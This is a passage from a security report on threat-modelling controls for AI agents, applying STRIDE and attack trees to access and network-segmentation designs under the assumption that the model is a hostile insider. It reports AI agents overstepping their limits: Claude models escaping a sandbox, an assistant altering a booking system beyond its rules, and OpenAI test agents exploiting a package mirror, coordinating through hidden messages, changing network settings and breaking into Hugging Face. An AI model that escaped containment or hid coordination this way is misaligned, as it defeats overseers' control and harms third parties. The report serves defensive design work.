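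4. Controls are there mainly for the occasions when good behaviour fails.
5. So the way to judge a control is to suppose that good behaviour has failed and see whether the control still works.

People are most likely to dispute the third premise. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged work, secretly gained access to restricted tools and lied about what they had done. They accept that behaviour in adversarial laboratory tests may not carry over to ordinary use, but the premise requires only that such behaviour be possible, and the evidence is strong enough to show that. The fourth premise depends partly on cost. If a control against the worst case costs more than the harm it would prevent, the company can reasonably rely on the model's good behaviour, as long as it documents that it is doing so.

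One objection is that the stance is too pessimistic, and that a company which took it seriously would never run an agent. This has some force against the NCC Group rule, because no company would let a known attacker read all its source code. A strict reading of the rule therefore forbids S1, and with it most of the agent's usefulness. The stance is weaker than the rule. Designers who adopt it keep S1 and work out what follows, assuming that the agent is hostile but not that its skill is unlimited. Sometimes they will find that nothing stops the agent. Companies already operate with similar gaps in their defences against people. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading AI developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated human insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

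Treating a model as an insider also doesn't require assuming that it means harm, although the word "adversarial" seems to attribute intent to it. The official US definition that Pistillo and colleagues quote covers an insider who does harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Martin and Mercer are themselves wary of attributing intent to software, and say that behaviour which looks like calculated deceit may just result from probabilistic reasoning applied to an ambiguous prompt. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The booking system should have refused these changes whatever the assistant's motives were.

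A hostile agent is a useful stand-in for a careless one. If no sequence of actions available to the model leads to the deployment credentials, the model can't reach them by mistake. But a control that stops the usual mistakes may still fail against a model that deliberately searches for a gap.

For many systems today, an outsider who steers the model by planting instructions in text it reads is probably a likelier threat than a model that attacks on its own. The agencies' guidance describes this as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted agent to do what they could not do themselves. For most controls it makes little difference who is behind the action, because the account, permissions and network are the same. Gekker and colleagues write mainly about agents directed by an attacker, and say that the vast majority of the work would also help if a model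 attacked on its own.

The outsider does change how much the agent knows. The assumption that "the model cannot find an unpublished flaw in the mirror" gives no protection if somebody who knows of one can tell the model about it. The profile therefore needs another line for help from people, and each assumption needs a note on whether it allows for such help.

An AI can also help human insiders. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares British guidance on human insiders with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for a company called RobotCorp. In a stance close to the one described here, the case assumes that the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended, and relies on monitoring and controls to deal with the consequences. The researchers were surprised that the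 case left out the influence an AI might have over employees, including help for those who already meant harm.

### How the stance exposes capability assumptions

An agent does harm of this kind only if it both attempts something and succeeds:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

A propensity assumption treats the first factor as close to zero, and a capability assumption treats the second factor that way. Either one is enough to make a design look safe. If everyone assumes the agent will behave well, nobody has a reason to ask what it could do, so the capability assumption goes unnoticed. Treating the model as an adversarial insider sets the first factor to one, so any remaining safety has to come from the second.

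Bishop and colleagues' scheme shows where each assumption enters a design. In their example, Mary is allowed to read patients' medical data to compile statistics. A computer can check that the request comes from her account but not what her purpose is, so the rule it enforces also lets her read the data to sell it. They describe four levels of policy, from what the owner intends to what is possible on the running system. The table applies these levels to S1 and S2, and its last column is an addition to their scheme.

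| Level | S1 and S2 at this level | What the step from the level above relies on |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner intends | The agent reads code only for its tasks and never obtains deployment credentials | |
| What a computer could enforce | The account may read the repositories but not the credential store | Propensity: the agent will not use its access for anything else |
| What the settings allow | The permissions on each server | Configuration: the settings match the rule |
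| What is possible in practice | Whatever the agent can do, including by exploiting flaws | Capability: the model cannot exploit the flaws that exist |

Bishop and colleagues say that software flaws "add rights" because they let people do things that the settings forbid. An added right is useful only to someone who can find and exploit the flaw, so the last row depends on the model's ability to do both.

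Without the propensity assumption, nothing else supports S1 if engineers have left passwords in the code, so the company has to remove them or accept the risk. Permissions still support S2, and to get past them the agent would need a flaw in the store's software or access to another account. The design therefore assumes that the model cannot obtain either one with the time, copies and help listed in its profile. The design didn't need this assumption while everyone expected the agent to leave the store alone.

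Treating the model as an adversarial insider leaves out the likelihood of an attempt. The company still needs to estimate that likelihood when it decides what to fix first, so evidence about the agent's behaviour becomes relevant again.

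## STRIDE-style enumeration applied to an access-control design

Analysts who suppose that the agent is hostile still need a systematic way to examine the design, and they can get one by applying the STRIDE checklist to each part of a data flow diagram in turn. STRIDE was made for finding threats, so to find capability assumptions, they also have to write down why they think a threat cannot happen and then question that reason.

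### Where STRIDE comes from

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) set out the six categories for Microsoft's product teams to use while designing a product. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack calls the article revolutionary because it was the first to structure the search for threats, although the public could not read it for over a decade.

| Threat type | Meaning | Property at risk | Example with the agent |
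|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another user or program | Authentication | The agent uses an engineer's account |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | The agent alters the main branch directly |
| Repudiation | Acting without leaving a reliable trace | Non-repudiation | Nobody can tell which copy of the agent made a change |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data one should not see | Confidentiality | The agent reads the deployment credentials |
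| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Availability | The agent overloads the credential store and blocks a release |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | Authorisation | The agent becomes an administrator of the repositories |

Kohnfelder and Garg put the misuse of legitimate access under a separate heading, "Beyond the basic threats". They wrote that Microsoft could do very little to protect a system whose administrator turned rogue, and that such threats needed policies and procedures as well as software. This affects S1, which lets the agent read every repository. Kohnfelder and Garg define information disclosure as exposing information to people who are not supposed to see it, so by their definition the agent's reading is not a threat, whatever it does with what it learns. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat-modelling methods, lists as a documented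 weakness of STRIDE that its categories don't indicate who is acting or whether anybody authorised the action.

### One element at a time

Microsoft's early threat-modelling sessions were mostly brainstorming. According to Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, this had problems of completeness and repeatability even among experts. The advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, and he suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see why. Microsoft's replacement was STRIDE per element, which rests on the observation that each kind of diagram element tends to suffer from particular threats. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006), in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, match them up as follows:

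- external entities: spoofing and repudiation;
- data flows and data stores: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service;
- processes: all six.

The team lists every element in the diagram and looks up the threat types that apply to each. For each element and threat type, it writes down how the threat could happen or why it could not. It then adds controls and repeats these steps until it is comfortable with the remaining risk.

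The pairings came from an unpublished analysis of security flaws, and Shostack does not claim that they apply universally. They focus on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates. A combination missing from the list could still occur, but Microsoft seldom had to fix it.

### Moving the agent outside the boundary

In the original diagram, the agent's container sits in the same network segment as the repositories, the credential store and the log store. Analysts often give little attention to flows inside a trust boundary like this one. Hernan and colleagues write that a strict theorist would see no need to worry about anything entirely within a trust boundary, since the designers have said they trust it, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. Their compromise is to spend more effort on the more exposed flows. That is sensible if the attacker is on the internet,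 but if the attacker starts in the segment, the flows inside it are the more exposed ones.

Their own example contains a way out. Sales staff send accounting files from their laptops to a server, and the first diagram shows the programs on both sides. In the revised version, everything on the laptop side becomes an external entity, because an attacker who controls a laptop does not have to use the company's program or follow its protocol. The same change works for the agent:

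1. Redraw the agent as an external entity, with one trust boundary between it and everything else.
2. Move whatever the agent can alter to its side of the boundary, including the programs and files in its container.
3. Make the agent the subject of every question, for example "How could the agent tamper with the log store?"
4. Refuse "it is inside the segment" and "it has permission" as reasons for dismissing a threat.

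Step 2 exposes a gap in S6, which doesn't specify where the program that records the agent's activity runs. If the program runs inside the container, it moves across the boundary with the agent, and the company is relying on records that the agent may be able to alter before they reach the store.

Published guidance supports parts of this procedure. nccdavid recommends treating models as untrusted sources and destinations of data, and Marshall and colleagues include a heading on changing how designers view trust boundaries. The procedure combines these ideas by putting the agent alone on one side of a trust boundary to find out which of its abilities the design rules out. This combination is not itself a standard.

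Redrawing the agent as an external entity leaves it with only two threat types, so the list no longer includes the threat that an outsider tampers with the agent, for instance by planting instructions in text it reads. The company still needs the original diagram to find attacks on the agent.

### S1, S2 and S6 in a table

The design document doesn't mention the program that checks the service account's permissions, but S1 and S2 both need one, so the table includes it as a process. The log store has an extra entry for repudiation, which Shostack's version of the method adds for stores that hold logs. The table omits data flows for brevity.

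The entries are what a team reasonably confident in its design might write. A dash marks a combination that the standard pairings leave out.

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Not applicable | – | Mitigated | – | – | – |
| Repositories | – | Mitigated | – | Not applicable | Not applicable | – |
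| Credential store | – | Mitigated | – | Mitigated | Not applicable | – |
| Permission check | Mitigated | Not applicable | Mitigated | Not applicable | Not applicable | Mitigated |
| Log store | – | Mitigated | Mitigated | Not applicable | Not applicable | – |

The team has dismissed all 18 threats, half because a control deals with them and half because they supposedly do not arise. Each dismissal needs a written reason. The analysts then apply the negation test to each reason by supposing that the model can do what the team assumed it could not. Some cells share a reason, so the 18 cells produce 11 rows.

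| Cells | Reason given | Suppose the model can... | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: spoofing | The agent already has this account | use its own account | Nothing to record, as it gains no new access |
| Agent, permission check: repudiation | S6 logs what the account does | work as many copies at once | Configuration: each record identifies the copy and its task |
| Repositories: tampering. Credential store: disclosure. Permission check: elevation | The account lacks the permission | find and exploit an unpublished flaw in server software | Capability: the model cannot do this with the time, copies and source code it has |
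| Repositories: disclosure | S1 permits the reading | pick out a few useful lines among millions | Configuration: the repositories contain no passwords, keys or alert rules |
| Credential store: tampering | S2 keeps the account out | send the store a request to change something | Configuration: the account cannot write to the store |
| Permission check: spoofing | Other accounts have their own keys | persuade an engineer to put a key in a task | Human performance: engineers never give the agent a key. Capability: the model cannot talk them into it |
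| Permission check: tampering | The agent cannot reach the settings | propose a change to settings kept in a repository | Human performance: the reviewer notices that the change widens the agent's access. Capability: the model cannot disguise it well enough |
| Permission check: disclosure | It answers only yes or no | work out from refusals which services exist | Nothing to record while the permissions hold |
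| Repositories, credential store, permission check, log store: denial of service | The agent has no reason to disrupt services it uses | send more than the services can handle | Propensity as written; configuration if the company sets quotas |
| Log store: tampering, disclosure | The account can only add records | ask to edit, delete or read records | Configuration: the store refuses, and the recording program runs outside the container |
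| Log store: repudiation | S6 keeps records for 30 days | follow one plan for longer than 30 days | Capability: the model cannot do this across separate runs |

Four of the 11 rows depend only on configuration, and an engineer could probably check most of those in a day. The most embarrassing gap is in the credential store. S2 rules out reading the store but doesn't specify whether the account can write to it, and a quick reader will assume it can't. An agent that replaced a working credential with a useless one could block a release without reading anything.

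The reason given for denial of service depends on what the agent will try to do, so it can't be used in an analysis that assumes the agent is hostile. A capability assumption could not replace it, because almost any program can send too many requests. The company has to limit requests or accept the risk. It should also decide what happens when the permission check is overloaded, because if the check lets requests through when it fails, an agent could gain unauthorized access by overloading it.

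S1 depends on S3 if the company keeps its permission settings in a repository, as many do. The agent can then propose a change to its own permissions, and the only obstacle is the engineer who reviews it. Someone reading S1 alone would think access control and code review were separate protections.

The last row gives the least obvious capability. Suppose an alert fires at the final step of a plan that began six weeks earlier. Staff read the logs, but the records of the early steps no longer exist. In the five-slot form, S6 lets staff reconstruct a harmful action only if the model cannot follow a single plan (the capability) for more than 30 days (the level) when it works in separate runs and leaves notes in its branch (the conditions). The level comes from the log retention period. Keeping the logs for a year would make the assumption much easier to satisfy, and would require some extra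 storage but no testing of the model.

### Anthropic's containment of Claude

A published design can be used to check whether real systems show the same mixture. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) covers three products. The chat service claude.ai can run code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code is a coding agent that works on the user's machine. Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs code on the user's desktop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

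Anthropic says that system prompts, classifiers and training change what an agent tends to do but not what it could do. In this report's terms, they support propensity assumptions. The company therefore relies first on limiting what the agent can reach. For example, Cowork's credentials stay in the host computer's key storage and never enter the virtual machine. This goes further than S2, where the store is in the same segment as the agent and only permissions prevent access.

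By the negation test, the design assumes the model cannot break out of the virtual machine, because if it could, the credentials might be within reach. Anthropic's evidence is that standard isolation software has withstood well-resourced attackers for years, while the components that failed were ones Anthropic had built itself. This is good evidence that the isolation will hold against attackers no better than past ones, but weaker evidence that it will hold against a model that can find flaws they missed. Anthropic also reports, without giving details, that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) to finish a task. The design partly allows for a more capable model, because two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's own operating system and would still work if the agent took full control inside the virtual machine.

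Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it wrote files, ran commands or used the network, and they approved roughly 93% of these prompts. The percentage alone shows little, because most requests may have deserved approval, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful ones users let through. Anthropic concludes that people pay less attention the more prompts they see, which undermines the human-performance assumption behind the control. It then added a sandbox in which Claude Code can work mostly without asking, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. The product now relies less on users' attention and more on the strength of the sandbox, and this reliance is partly a capability assumption.

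The post also describes failures that made Anthropic revise its assumptions about trust boundaries:

- It had assumed that files in a project folder could do no harm before the user agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before it processes the project's settings.
- It had assumed that an instruction typed by a user reflects the user's own wishes. In an internal exercise, an employee unknowingly passed on a colleague's harmful instructions, and Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 runs.
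- It had assumed that traffic to an approved address was safe. Anthropic now regards approving an address as granting the use of every function available there. (The mirror in S5 is an approved address in this sense.)

Another problem was that the virtual machine confining Claude also kept out customers' security software, so the customers' staff could not monitor what happened inside it.

None of these problems required an unusually skilled model. They came from mistaken beliefs about configuration and people, like most of the rows for S1, S2 and S6. A company trying this kind of analysis should expect many of its early findings to be equally mundane. Anthropic's list is poor evidence that capability assumptions are safe, though, because it contains only failures that somebody noticed and Anthropic chose to publish.

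### Starting from assets

A team can also start by listing the assets it wants to protect, then consider how somebody might get at them. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* compares this to thinking about what you want to protect in your house. It adds that some people misread "asset" as meaning an element of the diagram.

The difference matters for S2. The store is an element, but the asset is the credentials, which may exist in several places. The deployment process holds them in memory while it runs, and there may be copies in a backup, in a repository's history, or on the laptop of an engineer who once released something by hand. S2 protects only the copy in the store. An analyst going through the diagram element by element could easily miss the others, because some of them aren't on it.

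Alert rules are another asset with no element of their own. They determine which actions prompt staff to check the logs. If engineers keep the rules in a repository, S1 gives the agent permission to read them. The assumption that the model cannot stay below the alert threshold is then much harder to defend, because the model no longer has to discover the threshold.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) presents an asset-centred method developed at Intel. It lists eight types of AI asset, including training datasets, model parameters and monitoring criteria, and nine degrees of control that an adversary might gain over each. Four concern reading, four concern writing and one is the power to withhold the asset. The paper calls these degrees "capabilities", meaning the access an attacker has obtained, whereas a capability assumption concerns skill. In the paper's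 terms, the example agent can "inspect" the repositories, "make arbitrary changes" to its own branch and "contribute" to the activity log, which means it can add entries but not read them.

Analysts then describe each known attack by listing the assets involved and the least control an attacker needs over each. Stealing encrypted data, for instance, requires reading both the data and the key. They compare these requirements with the control an adversary could gain in the analysts' own system, and can reuse the comparison when new attacks appear.

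Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also want defenders to write down and justify their assumptions about components from elsewhere. Acceptable justifications include the producer's reputation, records of the component's origin, and how much researchers have studied it. For the mirror in S5, these would support only a trust assumption, and they would not change if the company installed a model far better at finding flaws.

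Starting from assets only helps with assets that somebody remembers to list, and it would probably not have revealed that S2 leaves out writing. But it works well with STRIDE. Microsoft's guidance on AI systems recommends starting with assets and asking what actions the system should never take. An answer such as "the agent never obtains a deployment credential" is already an outcome, the form required for the negation test. The team can then apply STRIDE to the elements that hold or guard each asset.

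### Keeping the number of threats manageable

Three sentences of the example design produced 18 cells, even without data flows. Shostack says a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements. With two to six threat types per element, a 150-element diagram would have 300 to 900 cells. *A Study on the Security Requirements Analysis to build a Zero Trust-based Remote Work Environment* (2024) used STRIDE per element and found 402 threats. A team that checked each of those threats against ten model abilities would have over 4,000 questions to answer.

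Some ways of reducing the number of threats are fairly harmless. The standard pairings already reduce it, and *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) explains that they exist partly to limit "threat explosion". Hernan and colleagues suggest merging similar elements that share a technology and a trust boundary. This is safe for finding capability assumptions if the same ability would defeat all the merged elements.

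The team can also reduce its work by testing each reason once, instead of in every cell where it appears, and listing the cells that depend on it. A reason such as "the account lacks the permission" usually assumes the model lacks one or two abilities, and it may appear in dozens of cells. In the example, this reduced 18 questions to 11. The reduction should be larger in a big system, where the same few controls recur throughout.

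Other shortcuts remove the capability assumptions that the analysis is meant to find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares ordinary STRIDE with a variant, eSTRIDE, which considers only threats to high-priority objectives and ignores threats to elements that analysts assume are already protected by a security mechanism. The priority rule is reasonable, but the second rule would discard every cell marked "mitigated" in the example, including all four that led only to a capability assumption.

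Microsoft's guidance is to set priorities by severity of impact and use likelihood to decide what kind of response a threat needs, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a widely used system. A likelihood estimate can hide a judgement about skill. "Very unlikely" may mean that few people would bother to try or that nobody has the skill, and a new model could change either. A team can safely drop a threat if the harm would be small or another row covers it. If the team drops it because they believe no model could carry it out, that belief is a capability assumption, and they should record it.

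## Attack trees applied to a network-segmentation design

STRIDE covers one element of a diagram at a time, but a route to the internet may cross several. The agent might need both a flaw in one program and an overly permissive setting on another machine, and a team that reviewed them separately could reasonably dismiss each one. The negation test can also miss such a route because it covers one ability at a time. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards to the combinations of steps that would achieve it.

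### AND, OR and impossible steps

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method using the example of a safe. The root of the tree is the goal, opening the safe, and below it are four ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. A step that the analyst doesn't break down further is a leaf.

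The analyst marks each leaf as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In Schneier's example, this leaves two possible attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

Each leaf marked "impossible" is an assumption, often about the attacker. Picking the lock of a safe, for example, is impossible for most people but not for some locksmiths. Schneier tells analysts to combine the tree with what they know of their attackers' skill, access and money, and warns that the leaves' values will change as attacks become easier. He also suggests using a tree to list a system's security assumptions, such as that nobody could bribe the programmers of the encryption program PGP, a use he had already named in a patent application of December 1996. The diagrams are older. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*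 (2013), a survey, credits the first threat tree to Weiss, and engineers had long drawn similar "fault trees" for accidents.

### Cut sets

Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* gives the diagrams a precise meaning. A tree stands for a list of attacks, and each attack is a collection of leaves. The order of the steps and the shape of the tree don't matter, so two trees that look different are equivalent if they produce the same list. In the paper's example, a tree for getting a free lunch at a restaurant reduces to six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window.

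A cut set is an attack that fails if any one of its steps is removed. The formal literature usually calls it a minimal attack. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) explains how to find cut sets with ordinary logic, by writing the tree as a formula, rearranging it into groups of ANDed steps joined by ORs, and removing whatever is redundant. Each remaining group is a cut set.

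Cut sets with few steps deserve attention first. *How hard can it be?* (2024), which applies attack trees to records of real attack campaigns, treats them as the main threats. In one campaign, the intruders' ways of getting in reduce to three cut sets, two of which each consist of a single software flaw.

A defender can stop an attack by blocking any one of its steps, but has to do this for every attack on the list. The tree therefore gives a set of assumptions, one for each attack, that at least one of its steps is blocked.

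### A tree for S4 and S5

S4 gives the agent's containers no route to the internet, and S5 makes the package mirror the only service the segment can reach. Both are meant to keep the agent off the internet, so the root of the attack tree is the agent reaching it. At a coarse level, the tree has three branches.

- Through the mirror, which requires both of these steps:
  - A1: find a flaw in the mirror
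  - A2: turn the flaw into a usable route
- Through the host, the machine that runs the container, which also requires both:
  - B1: leave the container
  - B2: find the host's network rules open
- Through another machine, which requires one step:
  - C1: get code past review that then runs outside the segment

B2 is in the tree because S4 covers the containers but doesn't mention their hosts. A host often has a second network connection for updates or remote administration, which people tend not to count as part of the segment. If S5 covers that connection, B2 is already false, but somebody would have to check whether it does. C1 is there because the company releases its software from the main branch and runs it on machines that can reach the internet. Neither S4 nor S5 covers those machines, so both sentences depend on code review.

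The next step is to give each leaf a type.

| Leaf | Type | How the company could show that the step is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Capability | Test whether the model finds flaws in this kind of software |
| A2 | Capability | Test whether the model can exploit a flaw once it has one |
| B1 | Capability | Test whether the model can get out of a container like this one |
| B2 | Configuration | Inspect the host's rules and try to connect |
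| C1 | Human act | Give reviewers harmful changes and count the ones they approve |

C1, like S3, depends on a capability. No standard seems to require labelling each leaf of an attack tree with one of the kinds of assumption described earlier.

### From cut sets to sets of assumptions

The tree has three cut sets, {A1, A2}, {B1, B2} and {C1}. With ∨ for OR, and letters written side by side for AND, the goal is

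A1A2 ∨ B1B2 ∨ C1

The design holds if this is false. To negate the formula, swap every AND with an OR and put ¬ ("not") in front of each leaf:

(¬A1 ∨ ¬A2)(¬B1 ∨ ¬B2)¬C1

Each bracket lists the ways to block one branch. Multiplying out means taking one item from each bracket, which gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 combinations. Any one of them would make the design hold.

| Denials | What the company has to believe | Types |
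|---|---|---|
| ¬A1, ¬B1, ¬C1 | The model cannot find a flaw in the mirror or leave its container, and reviewers stop harmful code | Two capability, one human |
| ¬A1, ¬B2, ¬C1 | The model cannot find a flaw in the mirror, the host's rules are closed, and reviewers stop harmful code | One capability, one configuration, one human |
| ¬A2, ¬B1, ¬C1 | The model cannot exploit a flaw in the mirror or leave its container, and reviewers stop harmful code | Two capability, one human |
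| ¬A2, ¬B2, ¬C1 | The model cannot exploit a flaw in the mirror, the host's rules are closed, and reviewers stop harmful code | One capability, one configuration, one human |

Each set is as small as it can be, because dropping any denial opens a branch.

*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) works out the same rule more carefully for security protocols. It proves that the weakest sets of assumptions that let a protocol meet its goal are the smallest sets that contain, for every minimal attack, an assumption that stops it. There is only one such set if each minimal attack has just one assumption that would stop it. Otherwise there are several, and none is weaker than the others. The agent's design has four because two of its cut sets can each be stopped by more than one assumption.

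The method also shows which assumptions a goal does not need. In the opening example, B sends A a fresh number and A signs it, so that B knows A is there. B needs to assume that A's key is safe and that the number is fresh, but not that its own key is safe. Similarly, a company that has closed its hosts' network rules does not need to assume, for this goal, that the model is unable to leave its container.

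The four sets are logically equal, but some are easier to defend than others. Those with ¬B2 will usually be the better choice, because they replace a claim about the model with one that an engineer can check. But an agent that has taken over a host may be able to change the host's own rules, so ¬B2 is a safe choice only if something outside the host, such as a separate firewall, enforces the rules.

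¬C1 appears in all four sets, so the company cannot keep the agent off the internet with network controls alone. Each set also contains a capability assumption about the mirror, which better network settings elsewhere would not remove, because both leaves on that branch are capabilities.

The company could instead change the design. If it put a firewall between the mirror and the internet that allowed connections only to a short list of package sites, the mirror branch would need another step, A3, which is to find that the firewall allows other destinations. The cut set would become {A1, A2, A3}, and the number of assumption sets would rise from four to six. One of the new sets is ¬A3, ¬B2, ¬C1. If the company relied on this set, it would not need to assume anything about whether the model can find or exploit flaws in the mirror. Adding a barrier to an existing route gives the company another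 assumption to choose from, provided the same ability does not defeat both barriers, while adding a new route means the company must make another assumption.

Listing every set soon becomes impractical. Ten cut sets of three steps each, with no steps in common, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets. Mittal and Thakkar prove that even deciding whether a sufficient set of at most a given size exists belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution. A team rarely needs the whole list, though. It can choose the denial it can best support in each cut set.

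The analysis should consider all the cut sets together, because one denial may block several. Mauw and Oostdijk show how treating them separately can overstate the cost of defence. Suppose an attack needs step X together with either Y or Z, and blocking X, Y and Z costs 3, 5 and 5 respectively. Blocking X is enough, for a cost of 3. But if an analyst lists the two attacks, {X, Y} and {X, Z}, and adds the cheapest defence for each, the total is 6, because the sum counts X twice.

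### How skilled the model has to be

A capability assumption needs to specify a level of capability, and an attack tree can help set it. Mauw and Oostdijk list the minimum skill an attack requires as one of the values that analysts can calculate from the leaves upwards. An AND node requires as much skill as its hardest step, and an OR node requires as much as its easiest branch.

Suppose the company rates difficulty from 1 to 5 and gives A1 a 5, A2 a 3, B1 a 4 and C1 a 2. It also finds that the host's rules are open. The mirror branch then needs a skill of 5, the host branch 4 and the review branch 2, so a model with a skill of 2 reaches the internet. If the company improves its reviews until C1 rates 5, the minimum skill needed to reach the internet rises only to 4, because the host is now the easiest way out. Closing the host's rules as well raises the minimum to 5.

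These ratings are invented, and a single scale is crude because a model may be excellent at finding flaws and poor at fooling a reviewer, or the reverse. The calculation is still useful for seeing which improvement would change the result.

The bigger weakness is that the tree may be missing a branch, so its assumption sets can look complete but be too small. Schneier admits that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack, and suggests giving the tree to somebody else to extend, perhaps several times over a few months.

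### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The control that failed closely resembles S5.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents' containers were supposed to get packages from internal mirrors, including one that ran JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI wanted agents to be able to install what they needed with less direct contact with outside systems. The network controls as a whole were meant to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations and let staff see which model had done what.

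These aims don't mention the models' abilities, but OpenAI could achieve the first two only if the agents couldn't use the mirror to get out. The report describes the controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how OpenAI understood the threat at the time.

Evidence against that understanding began to appear about two months before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Assumption it counted against |
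|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent left a note on the mirror asking for a missing file, and others found notes like it | Agents in separate runs cannot communicate |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror, partly with information from one another | The model cannot find and exploit a flaw in the mirror |
| 26 June | Agents used another, previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the mirror | The same |
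| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to agents using the mirror to exchange messages and move through the network, and advised that the test did not have to stop | Staff will stop a harmful activity once they see it |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had compromised the mirror, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had used to become administrators | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror | The agents cannot find another flaw |
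| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |

OpenAI reconstructed much of this information afterwards, so its staff did not have all of it at the time. But an agent had tried and failed to get out through the mirror on 8 May, and the report says that an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access around 26 May.

Some of the evidence was public. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the paper that introduced ExploitGym on 11 May. The best two models had solved 157 and 120 of its tasks. Each task starts from a flaw that somebody has already reported, so the results are evidence about A2 (exploiting a flaw) more than about A1 (finding one). A designer who read the paper could no longer safely assume ¬A2, but might still have defended ¬A1. Evidence against ¬A1 came from OpenAI's own systems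 about two weeks later.

### The incident on the tree

The events of 9 July follow the example tree closely. An agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox (B1). It then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so B2 was false. The agent got out through the mirror instead, using A1 and A2. The report doesn't describe any attempt to get out through code review.

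A company relying on ¬B1 would therefore have been wrong, and one relying on ¬B2 would have been right, at least that day. Neither choice would have helped with the mirror. The tree's match with the incident is only weak evidence for the method, because anyone who draws the tree now already knows what happened. Only a tree drawn in April could show that a team would have included the right branches.

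The network configuration did not stay reliable either. On 19 July, agents changed OpenAI's cloud network settings in a way that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. This activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Coordination between agents changes the conditions under which the tree's leaves are true, although it has no leaf of its own. An isolated agent must complete every step under an AND node itself. If agents can exchange messages, one can find a flaw and another can turn it into a route, and thousands of attempts can contribute to a single result. An assumption tested on one agent at a time would not cover this coordination.

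The research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of these agents later took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their review covered only 7 to 13 July, so these figures leave out the months when the agents started leaving notes.

At first, the agents could communicate without exploiting anything, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the mirror that let them leave files for one another. An engineer could have found this channel in the configuration by asking who could write to the mirror and who could read what they wrote. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research workloads in early July, but within days agents had found another way to leave messages on the mirror. OpenAI had trained their model while the earlier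 message board existed, so the assumption now had to hold for a model with some practice at breaking it.

### Unexpected capability or neglected security

OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of unexpected coordination, previously unknown flaws and indirect network paths, and concludes that it needed to strengthen some controls because of what the models could do. Others put more emphasis on the models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider this the first real case of losing control of an AI system in a way that researchers had long feared. Willison (2026) notes that Artifactory's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight different flaws. This makes a single lucky find unlikely, although some of the eight may come from OpenAI's later investigation.

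Many security specialists saw the incident as much more ordinary. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a major operational failure, because OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another and then connected them all to one component with network access. He points out that engineers have for decades built sandboxes on the assumption that somebody will eventually get out. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian news report, quotes four specialists with similar views. One of them, Martin Boone, would expect an isolated test environment to have no physical connection to the internet. According to InfoQ (2026), some commentators suspected that the phrase "rogue AI" was marketing.

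Typing the failures helps to show what the two sides disagree about.

| What failed | Type | Diagnosis it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found and exploited unpublished flaws in the mirror | Capability | Unexpected capability, at least in May |
| Agents could reach arbitrary outside addresses through the mirror | Capability and configuration | Both |
| Separate agents used the same credentials on the mirror | Configuration | Neglected security |
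| Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June | Human act | Neglected security |

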